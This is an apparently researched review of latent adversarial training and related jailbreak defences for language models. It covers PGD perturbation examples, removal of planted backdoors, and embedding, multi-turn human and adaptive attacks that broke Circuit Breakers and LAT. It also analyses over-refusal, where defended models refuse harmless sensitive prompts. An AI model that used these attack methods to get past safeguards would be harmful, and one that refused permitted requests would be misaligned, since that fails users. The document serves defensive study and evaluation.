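That search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the algorithm computes how a tiny change to each number in the perturbation would affect the loss, then moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, the algorithm shortens it to ε. This takes far less compute than searching for a jailbreak prompt, because an activation can change by any small amount, while a prompt can change only by whole tokens.

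### A worked example

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation h = (0, 1) at some layer. Later layers compute a refusal score w·h, where w = (3, 4), and the model refuses whenever the score is above 0. The score here is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so the model refuses.

Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The most damaging perturbation of length 1 points directly away from w. Since w has length 5, that perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8). It moves the activation to (−0.6, 0.2), where the score is −1.8 + 0.8 = −1, and the model stops refusing. The worst perturbation of length ε lowers the score by 5ε, so in this example the model still refuses under it only if ε is below 0.8.

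To bring the worst-case score above 0, training has to move the activation further from the boundary where the score is 0. For example, it could change the earlier layers to produce h = (0, 2). With the original w, the score would then be 8, and the worst perturbation of length 1 would lower it only to 3. Making w longer instead doesn't help. With the original h and w = (6, 8), the score also doubles to 8, but the worst perturbation lowers it by 10, to −2.

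This protection is limited, since a perturbation of length 2 would still lower the score to −2. Perturbations in other layers can also overcome it. If an attacker adds one of length 0.7 at an earlier layer, and the layers in between make it three times longer, it arrives with length 2.1 and lowers the score to −2.5.

A jailbreak prompt also replaces or adds tokens, which can move the activations more than ε away from those for the original request. LAT can stop a prompt that does this only if what the model learns from small perturbations carries over to larger changes. Even within the bound, LAT doesn't guarantee that a real model will be robust, because PGD can miss the worst perturbation and training covers only a sample of prompts.

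### Untargeted training for failures nobody has found

The search described so far is untargeted, since it looks for any perturbation that makes the desired reply less likely. Casper and colleagues used this version, and they wanted the perturbations to stand in for inputs that developers hadn't thought to test. They weren't trying to stop attackers who can alter activations.

Casper and colleagues argue that a model gradually turns its input into more compressed and abstract representations, so a failure that is hard to find among all possible inputs might be easier to trigger from the activations. Some activations that the search reaches can't come from any real input. Casper and colleagues see this as the method's potential strength, because it lets training cover failures that no known input triggers. But training may also cover states that would never occur. To reduce this risk, they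 kept each perturbed activation within the range of values in the current batch.

They tested the method mainly on trojans (or backdoors), hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They planted trojans by fine-tuning models on poisoned data, then fine-tuned the models again on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial perturbations of the activations (LAT), adversarial perturbations of the input, or random perturbations of the activations.

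LAT had its largest advantage over input perturbations on an image classifier. Each method was scored on how well it traded ordinary accuracy against robustness. LAT improved that trade-off 68% more than input perturbations did, both for 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack and for trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. On a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%.

Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in Llama-2-7B-chat in two experiments with different fine-tuning data. LAT removed the trojans better than input perturbations in one experiment and worse in the other. In some configurations, all three methods made a trojan more entrenched. The researchers also found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε. They didn't test jailbreaks and left targeted perturbations to future work.

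### Targeted training

An untargeted search can succeed without producing anything harmful. Suppose the toy model, before training, also computes a score for a harmful answer using u = (4, −3), that nonsense always scores 0, and that the model gives whichever reply scores highest:

| Perturbation of length 1 | Refusal | Harmful answer | Nonsense | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −3 | 0 | Refusal |
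| Untargeted: (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | −3 | 0 | Nonsense |
| Targeted: about (0.14, −0.99) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 | Harmful answer |

The untargeted perturbation suppresses the refusal as far as possible but doesn't change the harmful answer's score. The targeted perturbation raises the harmful answer's score relative to the refusal's. Training against the targeted perturbation therefore covers the failure developers care about, in which the model gives the harmful answer.

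Sheshadri and colleagues introduced this targeted version for jailbreaks. Their training set pairs each harmful request with both a harmful reply and a refusal. The search and the training step use mirror-image losses:

Search loss = −log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal))

Training loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply))

The researchers compute two terms of the training loss with the perturbation present. One is −log of the refusal's probability, and the other is −log of one minus the harmful reply's probability. Suppose the perturbation makes the model assign a probability of 0.3 to the refusal and 0.6 to the harmful reply. These terms then add up to −log 0.3 − log 0.4, or about 2.1. If training changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.05, the sum falls to about 0.16. A further term, computed without any perturbation, preserves the model's behaviour on harmless conversations.

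Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the search for a perturbation and the training step use different replies. After trying various layers, they chose four spaced through the network, each with its own limit on the size of the perturbation.

These losses don't require the model to lose its harmful knowledge. In the toy model, moving the activation from (0, 1) to (0, 2) changes the refusal's score to 8 and the harmful answer's to −6. No perturbation of length 1 can then make the harmful answer win, so training has succeeded. But u hasn't changed, and a targeted perturbation of length 2 makes the harmful answer win. A real model could similarly achieve a low loss by making its refusals harder to overturn.

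### Perturbing the input embeddings

A related method perturbs the input embeddings, before the first layer. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) tested whether this protects a model against attacks made of ordinary text. They search for perturbations that push the model towards a harmful reply. One version, CAT, keeps R2D2's three-part loss, including the training on ordinary conversations. The other, CAPO, compares the trained model's probabilities with the original model's and needs no ordinary conversations.

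Perturbing embeddings saves computation, as perturbing deeper activations does. Computing one attack takes 2,570 passes through the model for R2D2 and 20 for CAT and CAPO. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that training with R2D2 takes at least 299 times as much computation overall as training with CAT or CAPO. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also gives lower computation as the reason for perturbing embeddings.

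The protection carried over to text attacks. On the first 40 test behaviours in HarmBench, PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% of the time against a model from the same family trained with CAT. Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, resisted every attack in the main comparison after CAPO training. But PAIR still had a high success rate against the CAT-trained versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B.

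When Xhonneux and colleagues repeated CAPO training without perturbations on a small Gemma model, the model became no more robust. CAPO's robustness gain therefore came from the perturbations, not from the extra examples of refusals. Larger perturbations made models more robust but less useful. Resistance to embedding attacks and to GCG was almost perfectly correlated (0.99) across a few versions of the Gemma model, but these are too few to show that the relationship holds for other models or attacks.

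The researchers also found that models could learn to refuse requests based on their grammar instead of their harmfulness. HarmBench's requests are mostly commands, and the R2D2 model refused the command "Tell me a story" but agreed when the researchers phrased it as a polite question. The same happened with harmful requests. Perturbing activations can't fully correct for such narrow training data, because every perturbation starts from the activations of a prompt in the data.

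### The 2024 jailbreak experiment

Sheshadri and colleagues combined embedding and latent perturbations. They used one language model to write harmful requests, a second to answer them and a third to write refusals. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two ways. One model had only refusal training, with losses that favoured the refusal over the harmful reply. The other had the same training with perturbations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The table gives attack success rates according to StrongREJECT, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all in per cent:

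| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Control of the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (another gradient-guided search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Very long prompts combined with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

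The fully trained model resisted every attack better than the original did, but scored 2.5 points lower on MMLU. However, refusal training alone produced about 84% of the improvement against both GCG and attacks that control the start of the reply. The perturbations made the clearest difference against PAIR, which succeeded more often after refusal training alone.

The Llama-3 experiment doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the embeddings from that of perturbing deeper layers. The experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat does, and it suggests that perturbing the embeddings produced much of the gain in robustness. When only embedding perturbations were added to refusal training, PAIR succeeded 3.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the original model and 6.5% for R2D2. Attacks that control the start of the reply succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the original model and 7.3% for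 R2D2. Adding latent perturbations as well gave the best average robustness of any version.

LAT also needed much less compute than R2D2. By Sheshadri and colleagues' count, it used 9 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 used more than 700 times as many as LAT. The difference in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much. Perturbing deeper layers as well as the embeddings required no extra passes, because a single search can adjust all the perturbations together.

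A targeted search worked better than an untargeted one. On Llama-3, untargeted LAT harmed general performance less and was nearly as robust against most attacks, but it did much worse against GCG and attacks that control the start of the reply. Both push the model towards a particular opening, which may be why training against a particular harmful reply helps.

HarmBench's classifier again gave higher rates than StrongREJECT. For PAIR against the original Llama-3 model, it gave a success rate of 54.0%, compared with StrongREJECT's 8.9%, although the comparisons between defences were much the same. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to jailbreak their trained Llama-3 model by hand. They found this relatively difficult, but some ordinary chat prompts worked.

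Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, later compared LAT and Circuit Breakers with their own defence, which adjusts selected features of the activations while the model runs. They used four newer models with up to 9 billion parameters. LAT reached higher peak safety than the runtime defence on three. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's usefulness more. Developers can also adjust the strength of the runtime defence after training, whereas LAT fixes the trade-off between safety and usefulness in the weights.

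In the same comparison, Circuit Breakers generally scored worst because its answers were barely fluent on three of the models. But Assogba and colleagues measured fluency on replies to harmful prompts, and Circuit Breakers is designed to garble those replies. This measure favours LAT, which trains the model to write a refusal.

### Removing backdoors without knowing the trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested LAT on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. Each model normally refused harmful requests but complied when the prompt contained a secret trigger. The task was to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, using only a general set of harmful and harmless replies.

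They began with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. They then ran DPO with LAT, using targeted perturbations at four layers. They scored the results with a separate model that gives safer replies higher scores. In one case, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT. In the weakest case, the scores were −4.6, −4.3 and 0.0.

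LAT improved on plain DPO for all five backdoors. It had little effect on scores on prompts without the trigger, and it lowered MMLU scores by less than a percentage point in all but one of the ten runs. The perturbations probably help because a trigger produces activations that lead to a harmful reply, and the search can find similar activations without the trigger.

This success contrasts with Casper and colleagues' mixed results, but the tasks differed. Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what the backdoor did and aimed their perturbations at that behaviour. The trojans in Casper and colleagues' language model produced meaningless strings, and their untargeted search used no information about them. LAT is therefore more promising for backdoors whose effects developers can describe in advance.

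The paper's third set of experiments applied LAT to unlearning, where it slowed relearning but did not prevent it. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour. They measured the models' outputs and left analysis of the mechanisms to later work, such as *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), which studied how LAT changes the way models represent refusal.

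### Perturbations without a fixed target

Later researchers changed how the inner search chooses its perturbations. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) introduced an attack on activations, a benchmark for measuring it and a training method to resist it. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes several other variants. ReFAT replaces the search with a single step that bypasses refusal by moving harmful activations towards harmless ones. Deep-Refusal removes refusal directions at random layers and tokens. DAT generates more varied prompts but still pushes the model towards a fixed harmful reply.

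Chen and colleagues argue that these methods all train the model against too narrow a range of failures. A real jailbreak might make a model answer directly, play a role, write code or switch languages. Targeted LAT mostly trains against direct answers, because those are the replies in its training set.

Their method finds 64 perturbations at once and needs no harmful replies. The search adds each perturbation at layer 10 and measures how it shifts the activations at layer 20, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts. It then maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is larger when the shifts are longer and point in different directions. For example, two identical shifts of (3, 0) have a nuclear norm of about 4.2, while (3, 0) and (0, 3) have a nuclear norm of 6. The outer step trains the model to refuse under every perturbation and to keep its original behaviour on harmless prompts.

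Target-free training improved most over targeted LAT against an attack that disguises requests as code. On Llama-3-8B, the average StrongREJECT harmfulness score for this attack, out of 100, was 22.3 for the original model, 19.2 after targeted LAT and 8.3 after target-free training. For GCG, the scores were 29.8, 4.5 and 2.2. Targeted LAT did slightly better against one attack, which places examples in the prompt. Refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests from OR-Bench rose from 10.0% for the original model to 38.4% after targeted LAT and 19.5% after target-free training.

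To test whether diversity was responsible, Chen and colleagues generated 512 perturbations for Qwen2.5-7B and trained one model on all of them and another on the 64 least alike. The two models were equally robust, and both were more robust than a model trained on one targeted perturbation at a time. This shows that using more than 64 perturbations adds little. But the researchers didn't train a model on 64 similar perturbations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of diversity from the effect of number.

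They also acknowledge a limit of all these methods. Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, but the activations that real jailbreaks produce may lie on a more complicated, curved surface.

### Cheaper training and the cost of gaps

LAT takes less computation than R2D2 but still more than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an eight-step inner search accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. The researchers reduced the computation in two ways. They ran the search on a smaller copy of the model, with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, and applied the resulting perturbations to the full model. They also froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

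These changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average and reduced the number of trained parameters to about 0.01% of the full model's. They also weakened the defence. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 2% with full LAT and 15% with the modified version. He and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show how well the modified version would stop a chat model from writing harmful answers.

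The experiments show how much LAT depends on where developers apply it. When the correction covered only the last token of the prompt, GCG succeeded against a small model 61% of the time. Extending it to the last 20 tokens reduced this to 26%. An attacker's changes to unprotected tokens can still affect the last one through attention. Corrections in the final layers also worked poorly, since by then the perturbation has affected most of the computation.

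Shrinking the smaller copy too far also weakened the defence. Removing half of its neurons instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate from 33% to 89%, because the perturbations found on the copy no longer worked well on the full model. The model learns little from training against perturbations when the inner search is too weak.

### Training on personality statements

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) asked whether LAT needs harmful examples at all. They trained models on 66 short statements about personality. The model had to agree with desirable statements and disagree with undesirable ones while the search pushed it towards the opposite answer. They hoped that strengthening a cooperative, conscientious character would also make the model more resistant to harmful requests.

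On Llama-3-8B, this reduced GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced GCG's rate only from 40% to 34%, while ordinary LAT reduced it to 0%.

The same experiments found damage from LAT that MMLU doesn't detect. The Llama-3 model trained with LAT scored 61.3% on MMLU, exactly as in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, fell from 75.4% to 45.8%. The model trained on personality statements scored 73.7% on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues' version of targeted LAT did much less damage, lowering Llama-3's average on three tests, including GSM8K, from 63.9% to 61.9%. The damage therefore seems to depend on how developers apply LAT.

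Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, developed the method further by using only undesirable statements, such as "I insult people", and training the model to reply that it did not agree. Within 30 training steps, which took minutes on one GPU, the success rates of plain requests and five kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B were close to zero. Scores on standard tests barely changed. Ordinary LAT used 4,947 harmful prompts, 75 times the number of statements in the new method, plus 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities.

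A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses anything that sounds suspicious. On a hard set of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the model trained on personality statements refused 66% and the LAT model refused 99%. Merzouk and colleagues take the 66% figure as evidence that training on personality statements does not cause indiscriminate refusal. In Le and colleagues' earlier experiments, however, this training led to refusals on 97.3% of these prompts, and LAT led to refusals on 99.6%.

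It is also unclear how much the personality traits matter. Merzouk and colleagues tried reversing the desired answers, shuffling them, and using traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests. All three changes eventually reduced the success of plain harmful requests to 5% or less, but they damaged general ability much more than the original version did. The choice of statements therefore seems to matter mainly for keeping the model useful. They suggest that disagreeing with undesirable statements suppresses a narrow direction in the activations, but have not yet tested whether this direction matches the one behind refusals of harmful requests.

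## What stronger attacks and false refusals revealed

In their developers' main tests, Circuit Breakers and LAT each kept every attack on Llama-3-8B below a 10% success rate. That rate depends on how hard the attackers tried and on how many harmless requests the defended model refused. Other researchers soon examined both factors, and by the end of August 2024 they had broken the two defences far more often than the original papers reported.

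### Stronger attacks on the input embeddings

Zou and colleagues' attack on the input embeddings succeeded on 15.7% of requests to Mistral-7B and 9.6% of requests to Llama-3-8B, both with rerouting. In July 2024, two researchers made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and ran it on the released Circuit Breakers models. It succeeded 100% of the time against both, without further tuning. The defence was the same in both tests, so the original figures mostly reflected a weak attack.

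Attackers can't normally use embedding attacks on a closed model, because it accepts only text from them. Undefended models are also vulnerable, and even the weaker version of the attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests to each original model. The 100% figure therefore suggests that rerouting gives little protection against an attacker who can manipulate embeddings, but it doesn't show what a chat user could achieve.

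The number of successes can also depend heavily on the grader, as it did when Simko and colleagues later ran embedding attacks on Circuit Breakers.

### Human attackers with a chat window

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested a more realistic attacker. They employed experienced red-teamers (people who look for a model's failures on a developer's behalf), most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before their release. The red-teamers could chat with the model for as many turns as they liked and choose from three levels of randomness for its replies. They couldn't see its internals or write the start of its replies.

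They attacked four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct: rerouting, LAT, Cygnet and DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviours. If that person obtained only part of the answer, a second started from scratch. A reviewer then checked each claimed success, and one more red-teamer could try if the reviewer rejected it. The language model GPT-4o made a final check.

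For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks on the three defences with public weights. The table gives success rates in per cent. The zeros for Cygnet are results Zou and colleagues had reported.

| Attack | Rerouting | LAT | DERTA | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | – |
| PAIR | 5.4 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
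| GCG | 2.9 | 2.9 | 35.0 | 0.0 |
| Average minutes per successful human attack | 13.9 | 17.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 |

Human attackers broke rerouting about six times as often as all the automated attacks combined, and LAT more than seven times as often. The human success rates are probably conservative, because GPT-4o rejected about one in nine of the jailbreaks against these two defences that human reviewers had approved.

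The human and automated rates still don't measure the same thing. The red-teamers had several turns and a choice of randomness settings, and sometimes a second or third person also tried. The automated attacks had a single turn and a limited number of search steps, but two of them could use the model's weights. Human testing also costs orders of magnitude more, so the results might differ at equal cost. Li and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that people are better attackers than programs.

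The experiment also doesn't show how much the extra turns mattered. About 92% of the successful attacks used more than one turn, but the attackers weren't restricted to one, so some of these attacks might have worked in a single message. Zou and colleagues had limited their claims to single-turn conversations, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* later looked for an explanation of why multi-turn attacks work in the models' activations.

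Comparisons between the four defences are also rough. At least six red-teamers attacked each one, but they weren't always the same people, and their skill varied. The gap between 51.7% and 75.4% is large enough to suggest that rerouting holds up better than LAT against human attackers, but part of it could come from differences between the red-teamers. They also didn't attack an undefended Llama-3 under the same rules, so we can't tell from this experiment how much protection either defence added. One red-teamer wrote that LAT felt only marginally harder to break than the normal model.

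Cygnet's 0% and 70.4% are harder to compare because they come from different teams, which may have given the model different instructions. In its online chat window, Cygnet also ends the conversation when it detects harmful content. The red-teamers used a programming interface that let them continue, but the 70.4% counts only answers they obtained before detection. Including answers obtained after detection adds 17 behaviours and raises the total to 77.5%.

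Even so, the defences ranked differently against human attackers. Cygnet had matched or beaten plain rerouting in every automated test, but people broke it more often than plain rerouting. A developer choosing between the two based on automated attacks would have picked the one that did worse against people.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Most of the automated attacks so far were general-purpose tools that researchers hadn't tailored to the defence they were testing. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against a particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had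 reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

Nasr and colleagues' attack on Circuit Breakers had a 100% success rate on HarmBench. The attacker was a language model that wrote prompts and learned from their scores through reinforcement learning. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely fooled the grader.

This result counts against Circuit Breakers more than the embedding result does, because the attack uses ordinary text. It also weakens the argument that people broke the defence only because they could spread a request over several messages.

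Nasr and colleagues mainly use these results to argue against static tests, which reuse a fixed collection of known attack prompts. Such collections are small, so a defence can overfit to them. A method that handles only familiar cases is still useful in most of machine learning, but real attackers look for unfamiliar ones and keep inventing new prompts. One defence against prompt injection had a 2% attack success rate on a static benchmark and 96% under an adaptive attack.

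If a defence blocks 99% of the prompts an attacker might plausibly write, a static test with one prompt per request would measure an attack success rate of about 1%. But if each attempt has an independent 1% chance, an attacker who makes N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. An adaptive attacker should need fewer, because each failure helps guide the next attempt.

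The same reasoning limits what any attack-based test can show. Nasr and colleagues write that a test can at best fail to prove a defence broken. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. People could therefore still have broken a defence that survived the search.

Their explanation of why Circuit Breakers failed is less convincing than the result. They group it with defences that train on existing attacks, but the Circuit Breakers training data contains harmful answers and no attack prompts. The criticism still applies loosely, because the harmful answers are fixed, with no search for new ones as the model changes.

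Nasr and colleagues did not test LAT, but they say that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the search for perturbations runs inside the training loop, as it does in LAT. Even then, they say, the robustness covers only the kinds of attack that the search explores. LAT searches only for small changes to the activations. A long conversation can change the activations much more, which may be why people broke LAT on three-quarters of the behaviours.

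### What a single jailbreak proves

Researchers also disagreed about how many successful attacks it takes to show that a defence is weak. In July 2024, Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a brief review of the newly released models. The reviewers used the Llama-3 model's weights to search for text that would make it begin its reply with a chosen opening. The standard opening didn't work, but the fourth one they tried did, and they called this a moderate vulnerability.

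A commenter on LessWrong objected that the reviewers had tuned the attack on a single request and then tested it on the same request, and thought developers could easily train a model against such openings. tbenthompson, who co-wrote the review, replied that the point was how easy it is to find a working opening, and that there are too many possible openings for this kind of training to be easy. Llama-2 and Phi-3, two other models that resist standard attacks well, had failed in a similar way.

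Another participant argued that one case is enough, because robustness concerns the worst case, not the average. The first commenter accepted that one success shows something but wanted to know how much harder the defence makes an attacker's work. If attackers needed four times as many runs to get an unreliable jailbreak, they would consider that a very strong result against GCG. They also warned that many apparent jailbreaks fail when the request needs detailed technical knowledge.

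One working prompt disproves the claim that no prompt works, but Zou and colleagues hadn't claimed that, and their own results include successful attacks. A single case is almost worthless as an estimate of the success rate, because one success in one trial is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100% at the usual 95% confidence level, even assuming the attacker didn't adjust the attack first. The later experiments with 240 behaviours and with adaptive attacks settled the matter in the reviewers' favour, but left the commenter's question about cost open.

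### Measuring the cost of an attack

A month before the review, a sceptic in another online discussion had given an 80% chance that someone would find good text jailbreaks for the researchers' openly released model within three months. A Circuit Breakers author was surprised that the figure wasn't higher, and thought it would be a tremendous advance if the defence held out against the whole community for more than a day.

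Reports of how long Cygnet held out vary, and the time to a first jailbreak clearly depends a lot on who is attacking. The same author said that the team had found a jailbreak by hand after about a week, and that invited jailbreakers had a very hard time. A commenter on the Confirm Labs review reported that one well-known jailbreaker had broken Cygnet in three hours.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power, as security researchers usually do, because they wanted to learn whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence secure in the way encryption is if, for example, a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. They leave attacks that need less computing power to later work.

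Both approaches have a use. A company protecting information that could help someone build a weapon needs to know whether a determined attacker will get through, but one trying to reduce everyday misuse may benefit from a defence that only slows jailbreaks, since many users will give up.

One way to measure cost is to plot the attack success rate against the computing power that the attacker spends. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes such an experiment on models of different sizes. The results lay close to straight lines when the researchers plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the attacker's compute. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a straight line means:

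Odds of success = k × (compute)ᵇ

Here k determines where the line starts and b determines how steeply it rises. The lines for larger models started lower and rose less steeply, so the attacker needed more effort for each further increase in the success rate.

The two kinds of improvement can look very different in a test. Suppose an undefended model has k = 0.01 and b = 1. One defence lowers k to 0.0001, and another leaves k alone but halves b:

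| Attacker's compute | Undefended | Lower start | Shallower slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The first defence looks excellent and the second looks mediocre or useless when the attack budget is small, but the second is better when the budget is very large. We therefore can't distinguish them from a success rate measured at only one budget, which is what most published figures for Circuit Breakers and LAT report.

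Li and colleagues come closest to measuring the effort a jailbreak takes, reporting averages of about 14 minutes per successful jailbreak for rerouting and 17 for LAT. That is not long for a skilled person who wants one particular answer. But the averages exclude failed attempts, and the red-teamers had no undefended model for comparison, so we don't know how much time the defences add. A malicious user with a single goal could also spend far longer than half an hour trying.

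### False refusals on two sets of harmless prompts

The two published measurements of false refusals also disagreed. The Confirm Labs review found that rerouting raised Llama-3's refusals from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, while Zou and colleagues found a smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots.

When a reader asked about the difference, tbenthompson ran both tests on five models, using 200 harmless English prompts for WildChat. These are the shares of prompts refused, in per cent:

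| Model | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The WildChat result roughly matches the original paper's, so neither side had made a mistake. The two sets contain different prompts. WildChat covers the range of what people ask chatbots, and most of its prompts are far from the boundary of what a model should answer. OR-Bench consists of requests that sound harmful but aren't.

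tbenthompson read the WildChat prompts that at least one model had refused and found that most of the refusals had little to do with harm. The Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, for example, or asked the user to clarify a request. In some cases, the automatic grader had simply mistaken an answer for a refusal. WildChat therefore shows how a defence affects ordinary use, while OR-Bench shows what it does to requests near the boundary.

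On those requests, the rerouted model seemed to react to individual words. It refused to help a person with Covid who was struggling to breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". It also refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who dealt drugs, whereas the original Llama-3 replied with sympathy. But the model can't be relying on a list of words alone, because another commenter pointed out that it also rejected harmful requests in French and others with no obvious trigger words.

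The result is more surprising because the retain set included XSTest. Training on its examples evidently didn't prevent false refusals of similar prompts in OR-Bench.

LAT has the same problem, as Chen and colleagues' results on OR-Bench showed.

Li and colleagues' red-teamers noticed false refusals too. In an optional survey, one wrote that the LAT model sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after it had refused a harmful one. With rerouting, a single burst of gibberish spoiled the rest of the conversation. Another red-teamer found that Cygnet wouldn't discuss some simple, harmless things, and one would not have wanted to use any of the models. These are the impressions of a few people who spent their time asking for harmful content, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would be affected.

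### How a stricter line can pass for robustness

A developer can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks by making it better at recognising disguised harmful requests or by making it refuse more requests that look suspicious. Both lower the attack success rate.

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and refuses everything above a threshold. Ordinary requests score from 0 to 3, harmless requests on sensitive subjects from 2 to 7, and jailbreaks from 4 to 9. If the scores are evenly spread within each group, lowering the threshold from 6 to 4 has these effects:

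| Threshold | Ordinary requests refused | Harmless but sensitive requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The scores are the same in both rows, so the model has become no better at telling a jailbreak from a harmless question, yet its attack success rate has fallen from 40% to 0%. False refusals have tripled on sensitive requests, but a test using only ordinary requests would show no increase.

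The rise in false refusals from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench suggests that Circuit Breakers succeeded partly by making the model refuse more readily, though it doesn't show how much of the success this explains. tbenthompson thought this made the improvement look smaller but still called the method a major step forward. Refusing more readily can't easily explain the results for attacks that control the start of the reply, where the model has to break off an answer that has already begun.

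To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare defences at the same rate of false refusals. Zou and colleagues did this for rerouting and probes, but they matched the rates on WildChat. In the example above, every threshold over 3 gives the same result on ordinary requests, so matching on those requests hardly restricts the threshold. The rerouted model and the probes could therefore have treated sensitive requests quite differently. Matching them on OR-Bench would be a stricter test.

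Some false refusals may be acceptable. One LessWrong commenter saw nothing wrong with refusing suspicious requests, such as one that asked for help installing Python without unauthorised access or illicit activities. tbenthompson replied that where to draw the line between answering and refusing is a separate choice from how well to defend it, even though moving the line is the easiest way to make attacks harder. A developer may reasonably choose a strict line, but the model's attack success rate is then hard to compare with that of a more permissive model.

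### LAT's safety and usefulness in a 2026 comparison

Assogba and colleagues measured LAT's safety and usefulness on four newer models. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT harmfulness score over 12 kinds of jailbreak. Their utility score is the average of three results: general knowledge (MMLU), fluency, and a test called IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, for example about an answer's length or format. The arrows show the change after LAT:

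| Model | Safety | Utility | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 74.2 → 65.5 | 65.7 → 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 84.4 → 60.8 | 81.1 → 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.2 → 35.9 | 84.5 → 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 84.7 → 83.1 | 80.2 → 76.5 |

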